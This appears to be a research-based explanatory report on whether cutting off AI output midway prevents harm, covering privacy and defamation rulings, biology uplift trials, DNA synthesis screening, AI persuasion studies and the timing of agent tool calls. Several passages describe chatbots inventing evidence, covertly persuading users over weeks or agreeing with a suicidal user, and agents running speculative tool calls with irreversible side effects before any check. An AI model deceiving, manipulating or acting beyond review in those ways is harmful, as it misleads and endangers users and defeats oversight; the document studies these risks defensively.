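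In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the English Court of Appeal decided whether somebody has to read the data, though the case concerned letters rather than chatbots. In 2019, the administrator of the Sussex Police pension scheme posted more than 750 benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The letters contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. Some came back unopened, and nobody knows what happened to most of the others. The High Court let only 14 claims go ahead, those in which someone had arguably opened and read the letter. It considered the rest near misses, like a lorry almost hitting a pedestrian.

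The Court of Appeal disagreed. The 432 members who appealed did not have to show that anyone had read their data, because the administrator had already processed it by storing it, printing it and sending it to the wrong place. The court also held that a claim does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. However, anyone seeking compensation for fear of misuse has to show that the fear was "well-founded", and the judges sent that question back to the lower courts to decide case by case. One officer's letter, for example, had gone to a house owned by the parents of an ex-partner with whom the officer had had disputes about money.

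On this reasoning, a chatbot that retrieves the wrong patient's file may break the law before it releases a token, because retrieving the file is already processing. A filter that catches the reply in the buffer prevents the disclosure but may not cure the infringement. It can still make the patient's fear of misuse hard to justify, and so reduce what the company has to pay. Removing the text from the screen a few seconds after release is weaker evidence against that fear, because a copy may survive.

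Defamation works differently, because a false statement harms someone's reputation only if it reaches other people. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about the American activist Robby Starbuck between August and October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. The court refused in July 2026. At this stage the judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't make Google liable.

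Under the judgment, a statement is published once someone other than its subject has received it, so Starbuck would have no claim if only he had seen the replies. The court inferred for now that others had seen them, partly because of the AI tool's alleged reply to him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that this figure came from the same tool that Starbuck accused of producing false statements. The judge left the point for later, when both sides can gather evidence.

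Under Delaware law, a statement can be defamatory even if the recipient doesn't believe it. A Georgia court had taken a different view a year earlier, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains. ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, but he lost his case. The user who received the reply admitted that he hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The Delaware Superior Court pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing the evidence, but that it couldn't itself yet tell which warnings Google's users had been shown.

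A Munich court went further and treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as the company's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google is contesting the ruling.

A defamatory reply can be as short as a leaked diagnosis. If a user asks whether a named teacher has a conviction for assault, "Yes" is a complete accusation. If an application removes a defamatory passage from a longer reply before the user reaches it, the provider could argue in its defence that no third party read it. The Delaware judgment refers to people receiving the statements, and the court didn't have to decide whether text that appeared on a screen unread would count.

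## How much dangerous know-how does a fragment carry?

How much part of a technical procedure helps someone depends on what they already know, whereas a door code works for anyone who has it. A beginner may need the whole procedure and still fail in the laboratory. A specialist who has been stuck for months may need only a single fact, or a yes or no about whether an approach works. The same sentence can therefore be useless to one person and supply everything another still needed to do harm, and a filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish between the two cases.

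Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model's help. One way to measure it is to subtract the person's chance of success without the model from their chance with it. Research on human performance uses the word more broadly, for any measurable improvement, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

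Uplift also depends on what the person could have used instead. The AI company Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave a novice more help with planning a biological attack than the existing model Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). By this measure, even a very dangerous fact adds no uplift if Kimi K3 also supplies it.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a model writes out a procedure of ten steps, each 60 tokens long. The table shows how much of the eventual uplift has reached four recipients after a given number of steps. The first needs all ten steps and can't work out a missing one. The second also needs all ten, but has a 50% chance of working out each missing step, so the chance of success after n steps is 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ. For the third, the steps help independently, like ten separate tips that each save a day's work. The fourth already knows every step except step 4.

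| Steps received | Needs all ten, can't guess | Needs all ten, guesses half | Each step helps separately | Lacks only step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.7% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.5% | 40% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A filter that stops the reply after 108 tokens cuts it off during the second step. That prevents all or nearly all of the uplift for everyone except the third recipient, who keeps between 10% and 20% of it. But if the fourth recipient had lacked the first step instead, the filter would have prevented none of that recipient's uplift.

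The provider doesn't know which step a person lacks. If each of the ten steps is equally likely to be the missing one, a reply that stops after three has a 30% chance of containing it. For each person the harm is all or nothing, but averaged over many such people it rises in a straight line with the number of steps given, as it does when the steps are independent.

Someone who lacks one step will also usually ask for only that step. The reply is then 60 tokens long, so a filter that takes 108 tokens to react can't stop any of it.

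The useful part can be even shorter. Suppose a specialist has eight possible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes six weeks to test. Trying them in random order takes 27 weeks on average. A model that names the right one saves an average of 21 weeks with a few tokens. Even a correct "no" about one of the other seven saves three weeks on average, provided the specialist trusts it.

A small gap can also hold up AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent met 41% of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed. This doesn't show whether a sentence would help a human specialist as much.

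### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much the models themselves helped.

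The participants had five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and they worked with a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They received no protocols and no training on the equipment. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main test was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. These results show no sign of uplift, but with only nine successes, the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

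The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues added an analysis after the trial that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. On that task, more people got part of the way, but no more of them finished.

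*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' chats and notebooks to find out what went wrong. Before any hands-on work, the participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 29 made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

The success rate was 20% among all who requested materials, but 41% among those with a workable choice. If everyone had made a workable choice and the 41% had held, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the others might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, a correct choice fits in a line or two, and weeks of further work could succeed only if that choice was right. Mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and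 colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift.

Neither the trial nor the reanalysis measured how much a fragment helps. Hong and colleagues compared free access to the models with no access, and no group received only half a procedure or a single fact. Their closest measure compared participants by tokens used per session. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but people who are struggling may ask more questions, so this doesn't show how much an extra reply helps.

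The participants were also beginners, who need all or most of the ten steps in the table, so their results can't set an upper limit on how much one answer helps a specialist. To measure that, researchers would have to give different parts of the same harmless procedure to different groups and recruit people with different amounts of experience.

### Tests on short answers, plans and experts

Beginners gain much more on questions they can answer at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The gains appeared on short-answer and coding tests. On the one long-form virology test, novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that models help with single answers before they help with whole procedures, though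 one long-form test is thin evidence.

Earlier studies of written plans found little benefit from using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. Both used models now far out of date. The review also suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which would put them close to the fourth recipient in the table.

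Reflection's trial comes closer to scoring fragments. Experts listed 14 elements that a workable plan must contain and weighted them by importance. The scoring covered both single elements and sequences of elements, so a half-finished plan can receive a score. But the trial was small, participants only wrote plans, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

Developers also publish system cards, which report what a new model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic's cards set one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its model Mythos 5 above the first threshold and below the second. It said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1,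 published in September, similarly concluded that the model can help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but does not replace rare experts.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by having teams of experts work with it for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier model Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours of work, which the teams did in at most 16 hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

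However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed literature and did computations well, but it overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability. The test also measures an expert's whole project, so it can't show how much of the saving came from any one answer.

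Anthropic responds by giving users different levels of access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This makes sense if a fragment's value depends on who receives it, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker with the same training may ask the same question.

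### Acceptable answers that add up

Several answers that each look harmless can together give someone knowledge that a provider would have refused to give in one reply. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore measure what the recipient has learned instead of whether each reply is acceptable. Let p₀ be how strongly the recipient believes in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and p₁ how strongly afterwards. The leakage is

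p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Multiplying the logarithm by p₁ gives a low score to a fragment that leaves the recipient still not believing the answer. The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. After multiplying by p₁, and using logarithms to base 2, the first rise scores 0.03 bits and the second 2.9.

A filter that scores each reply separately can miss how much a whole exchange leaks. Suppose a forbidden question has eight possible answers, and the recipient initially thinks they are equally likely. Three replies raise the recipient's belief in the right answer from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to certainty. Scored separately, the replies leak 0.25, 0.5 and 1 bit, so a filter that allows up to one bit per reply would pass all three. Scored as one exchange, they leak 3 bits, which is more than the separate scores' total of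 1.75.

The measure tracks belief, not ability. A beginner and a specialist who both start at 1/8 and end in certainty get the same score, although perhaps only the specialist can use the answer. The measure also requires knowing p₀. Glukhov and colleagues used a language model as the recipient and could read its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each answer, but a chatbot provider can't do that with a person.

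Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence keeping leakage below a fixed limit must also make the model less useful to people with harmless purposes, because they need much of the same information. One defence they describe returns an empty reply at random, more often when the possible leakage is larger, so a student with an ordinary question would sometimes get no answer.

As with the questions about the ex-partner's office, a filter that checks one reply at a time lacks the evidence it needs, and checking each reply faster doesn't help. Training a model to answer in general terms, without operational details, can reduce what each reply adds, but the model still has to judge which details matter.

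Checking a user's whole history would supply some of the evidence, but it would also raise many false alarms. Suppose one user in 100,000 is collecting fragments for a dangerous purpose, and a detector catches 90% of such users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,100 innocent people for each dangerous one it caught. Those numbers are invented, but dangerous users are surely rare, so it would make more sense for a flag to lead to a closer look than to a ban.

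### How short a piece of DNA should suppliers check?

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. A customer sends a sequence of nucleotides, the four "letters" of DNA, and the company produces the molecule. Many companies first compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Any rule for this screening has to set a minimum length, below which a company may skip the check.

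The US government's 2024 framework set the minimum length for gene synthesis screening at 200 nucleotides and planned to lower it to 50 on October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Laboratories can join short pieces into longer ones, so a 200-nucleotide minimum leaves a large gap in screening. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists the reduction to 50 among the points on which government plans, bills and industry standards agree.

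Shorter fragments are harder to recognise because they contain less information. At two bits per nucleotide, 200 nucleotides hold up to 400 bits and 50 hold up to 100. Screening software still seems able to detect short fragments. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening tools on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

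Some fragments also occur in harmless organisms. The 2024 framework did not count a sequence as dangerous if an identical one exists in an unregulated organism or toxin. A filter for text needs a similar exception because much of any dangerous procedure is ordinary laboratory practice found in textbooks.

The lower limit came later than planned. US screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and later became a condition of federal funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to the US government's ASPR page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026.

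NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that new rules will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and report flagged orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The old system relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

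The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers all suppliers.

A minimum length doesn't solve the problem of accumulation either. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but warns that it leaves a gap when someone splits an order among suppliers. Each supplier then checks one harmless-looking order, much as a filter checks one harmless-looking reply.

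One remedy is to keep records that investigators can later combine. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed in June, calls for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening. Its text, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, refers to single sequences that "would not raise concern in isolation". The new policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years.

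Chatbot providers could also keep records, but these would contain far more than purchases, including people's medical worries and half-formed ideas. Providers would also have no equivalent of the 50-nucleotide limit. A supplier can count nucleotides and compare them with a list of dangerous sequences, but a person can phrase a missing step in countless ways, and it may be a single word if it answers the right question.

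## Does cutting off a manipulative message undo its effect?

Stopping a manipulative message partway helps only if the rest would have added to the harm. A cruel remark to someone in crisis may harm them in a single sentence. A reader can come to believe a false claim just as fast, although a good correction removes much of its effect. Changing someone's political views usually takes more text, but the first few hundred words seem to produce a large part of the change.

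*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most experiments with AI test persuasion, although in some the chatbot hid its aim or made up facts.

| Case | Likely harm curve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel sentence to someone in crisis | Jumps to 1 within the sentence | Individual cases, no experiments |
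| False claim | Jumps once the reader has understood the claim, can fall after a correction | Many experiments, often with invented news reports |
| Persuasive conversation | Rises quickly, then flattens | Several large experiments, but none that cut a message short |
| Covert argument over weeks | No clear build-up | One field experiment |

### One sentence to someone in crisis

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their family would be better off without them, and the chatbot agrees. The agreement takes a few tokens, and the person reads it about a second later. Only a buffer or a check before release can prevent the person from seeing it.

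OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Nobody can ethically test what a cruel reply does to suicidal people, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over her boyfriend's suicide. She had encouraged him in many text messages, but the judge based the conviction mainly on a phone call in which she told him to go back after he had broken off the attempt. After a 14-year-old boy died in Florida in 2024, his mother filed a lawsuit that quoted his last exchange with a Character.AI chatbot, in which the chatbot replied in a few words.

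In both cases the short statement followed a long series of messages, so nobody can tell what effect it would have had alone. A filter that blocked only the final sentence might have saved a life or acted months too late.

Some time also passes between reading a sentence and acting on it, so a filter that reacts too late to hide the sentence can still prompt the service to show a crisis line or alert a member of staff.

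### A false claim, once read

People often keep relying on a claim after they learn it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. Later in the same report, they read that there was no evidence against the company. Many still thought the company should take responsibility. This can happen even when people remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

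Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, disagree about how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues estimated the remaining influence at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. They also found that corrections work less well after a delay or after the claim has been repeated, which favours a service that corrects itself within seconds.

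The effect of a false claim about a person may be easier to undo. In all three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?*, one negative claim strongly lowered people's opinion of someone. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, a retraction could therefore largely repair the person's reputation, provided that the people who read the accusation also read the retraction.

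A detailed correction can reverse the effect of a manipulative conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for the theory, sometimes inventing evidence, and raised their belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, they learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

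This correction was much more thorough than the brief retractions in most of the older experiments. It also came straight after the false claims, and the result doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. Still, it suggests that a service can repair the effect of a false claim it has already sent if it says exactly what was wrong. An application that only removes the text from the screen doesn't explain the error, and may leave the reader wondering which part was false.

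### How much of the effect comes from the first few hundred words?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for political positions in either a conversation or a single 200-word message. The conversations averaged seven turns and were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that conversation persuades people much more than one generic message.

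In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A single message written for each person had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (plausible range 58% to 101%). In another experiment, they cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and found no loss of effect, although the comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half. The effect fell sharply only when they told the model to avoid facts and arguments.

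These comparisons probably overstate how much a reply that stops midway influences a reader. A model that writes a 200-word message fits its whole argument into that space, while the first 200 words of a longer reply may be little more than an introduction. So although the results suggest that a filter that reacts after 200 words is mostly too late, it may prevent more of the effect than they imply.

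*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to estimate the curve because it also includes a count of the factual claims in each conversation. The AI persuaders wrote 294 words per message and moved people's views by 13.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and a human writing speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points. The number of turns hardly changed, so the AI kept about 70% of its effect with less than a fifth of the words.

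The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the AI and human persuaders, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount to the persuasive effect. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

If the same pattern holds within a single conversation, the share of the effect already done after n claims is roughly

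H = 1 − k × ln(37 / n)

Fitting this to the AI with short messages gives k = 0.268. Fitting it to champion debaters, who moved people by 8.3 points with only about three claims per conversation, gives k = 0.160. The table assumes the claims are spread evenly over a conversation of about 1,900 words.

| Text stops after | Claims read | Effect already done, based on the short-message AI | Effect already done, based on the debaters |
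|---|---|---|---|
| 108 tokens | 1.6 | 15% | 49% |
| 250 tokens | 3.6 | 38% | 63% |
| First full reply (392 tokens) | 5.7 | 50% | 70% |
| Half the conversation | 18.5 | 81% | 89% |

These figures are rough, especially in the top rows. The debaters' column is probably too high, because debaters also persuade in ways that counting claims doesn't capture. Even so, the estimates suggest that stopping the text after 108 tokens would prevent at least half of the effect, while stopping halfway through the conversation would prevent at most a fifth.

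Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured how beliefs change during a conversation more directly. GPT-5 argued with people over four turns, and they rated their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped, 44 hardly changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The sample is small, and asking for a rating after every message may have affected people's responses. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) similarly found that people changed their stance less often as a conversation with an AI went on.

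No one seems to have measured what readers believe after a persuasive AI message is cut off midway. Researchers could test this by stopping the same message at random points for different readers. They would also need to vary what readers see at the cut, since a notice that content was removed could make some people suspicious and others curious.

These estimates are all about opinions, but many manipulators want people to do something, such as send money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their minds and the worst for changing what they did. The curve for a scam could therefore look quite different, for instance if most of the effect comes from a direct request near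 the end.

### Warnings that come first

A warning before the conversation starts can reduce its effect, but saying only that the text comes from an AI is not enough. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages moved people's views of policies by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

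Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same with a live chatbot that argued for a policy to 1,500 British adults. Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in another group that also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this evidence suggests that doing so does little to reduce persuasion.

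A warning can help even if it doesn't reveal what a particular chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

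A filter that catches 80% of manipulative replies would have to stop them before 40% of the effect is done to do as well as that, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. On the estimates above, the reader reaches that point after between 45 and 200 words. A provider could show the general warning to everyone without having to detect manipulation, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to such notices. Participants in both studies saw the warnings before the conversation, so the studies don't show whether a notice halfway through a reply would also work.

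### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades even if no filter cuts the message off. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In their 2026 experiments, they found that an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months. Someone who wants lasting influence would presumably have to keep repeating the message, and a company that runs a popular chatbot could try to do that.

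*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. The researchers built a chatbot and let participants use it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

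The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

This is partly because the covert argument rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. But people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument were no more persuaded than those whose chats had offered the fewest, even though they saw more than twice as many persuasive conversations. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up in the effect.

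The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. That supports the case for stopping a message early, since about a quarter of the words had much less than the full effect. The comparison is loose, because a passing remark in a chat about household bills differs from the opening of a sustained argument, and the survey often came days or weeks after the remark.

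The result may not hold for a company more determined to persuade people, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to be persuasive. But they tested only one issue, and few Americans feel strongly about it, which should have made people easier to move. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in experiments have not shown up in the real world. Even so, a one-point shift could decide a close election.

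A filter that checks one reply at a time would flag little in a 54-word remark about basic income, which would be a fair answer to many questions. Users noticed only a little. They rated the covert chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more political.

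## When does a tool call take effect, and can it be taken back?

A tool call does not take effect as soon as the model finishes writing it. If a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking, for example, the call goes through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | If everything stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The model writes the tool's name and the booking number | The booking stands |
| Parsing | The application turns that text into a request its code can use | The booking stands |
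| Dispatch | The application sends the request to the hotel | The booking may or may not stand |
| Commit | The hotel's system makes the cancellation final | The booking is gone |

If the model leaves out the booking number or misspells the tool's name, parsing normally fails and the hotel never receives the request. The application should therefore check the call in the pause before sending it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how some applications also show the call to the user as the model writes it. But at 50 tokens a second, a 40-token call takes 0.8 seconds to write, which is hardly enough time to object. If a person needs to review the call, the application has to wait for their response before sending it.

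Once an agent sends a tool call, the outside system controls when the change becomes final. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that changes database records. The database had committed the change by the time the tool reported back, and a rollback command had no effect. If the connection fails after the call is sent, the agent may not know whether the request arrived. Resending the request is harmless if it was a cancellation, but may send the money twice if it was a payment.

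A check before dispatch adds a delay that is small compared with the time agents already spend on tools. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *SPORK* that waiting for tools took up 16% to 37% of the total time on three sets of tasks. One way to get rid of that wait is to start the tool early.

### Tools that start before the model has finished

*Conveyor* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts a tool as soon as the model has written enough for it to work with. A program that runs Python code, for example, can execute one line while the model writes the next. In the paper's example, a model writes a short script that plots a sine wave, and every line but the last can run before the script is finished. One of those lines saves an image file, so the script has a side effect while the model is still writing it.

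This shortened the time to complete a request by up to 38.8%, but made almost no difference for calculators and databases. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes a similar method, which runs each piece of code as soon as it is complete enough to execute.

A check can still stop a line that deletes a folder, because the line must be complete before it runs. But the check has to decide without knowing what the rest of the script would do. If it waits for the whole script, as it could with an ordinary tool call, the folder will already have been deleted.

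Bai and colleagues' software can start a tool even before the model has written any of the call. After the first token of the model's turn, the software copies the text so far and makes the model continue the copy with a tool call. If the model gives this guessed call a high enough probability, the software sends it to the tool while the model continues the original text. In one example, the model reasoned for about 2,000 more tokens and then wrote exactly the call the software had guessed. At 50 tokens a second, that is a head start of about 40 seconds.

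The early guesses often get the arguments wrong. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the first guess had the right tool 98.3% of the time but all the right arguments only 7.6% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, the guesses had all the right arguments 97.5% of the time. When a guess is wrong, the software discards the result and runs the call that the model actually wrote. The answer is unaffected, but a search company may have received a query that the model never wrote. If the tool deletes files, a wrong guess could delete the wrong file.

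A filter that reads the model's main output can't prevent this, because the harm comes before the first token of the real call. The check has to run at dispatch, where it can inspect guessed calls as well as real ones.

Several research systems distinguish tools that change things from tools that only read. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), people sort the tools by hand, and those with side effects wait for a final confirmation signal. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) rules out running such tools early unless their effects can be undone. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs guessed actions in isolated copies of the agent's workspace and commits the results, in the right order, only after validating them. With this staging, a set of 100 programming tasks still ran 1.31 times as fast.

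*ETA* (2026) instead saves a snapshot that the software can restore if the guess was wrong. Restoring it can recover the agent's own files but can't unsend an email. The system also cuts the model's reasoning short once the guess has stopped changing and the tool's result is available, which leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read.

### When tokens are movements

Robots leave less time for a check. RT-2, a language model from Google DeepMind presented in 2023, wrote each movement as a string of eight numbers. One number controlled whether to stop, six controlled how the gripper moved and turned, and one controlled how far it opened. The largest version wrote one to three of these commands a second.

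A check could read all eight numbers before the arm moved, but it had only a fraction of a second. The numbers also don't show whether a cup or a hand is in the way, so a useful check needs the camera image too. Later models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) generate up to 50 small movements at once. A check can then inspect a longer stretch of motion, but the scene can change while the robot carries it out. Stopping the arm between movements limits the damage but doesn't undo it.

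### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls by whether anyone can reverse them, assuming each call works as requested. They drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a database | Act freely | 62.1% |
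| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact previous state | Saving a version of a project | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable state | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time | 7.3% |
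| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Overwriting database records | Never act alone | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4. These are counts of tools, though, and agents may use some of them thousands of times as often as others.

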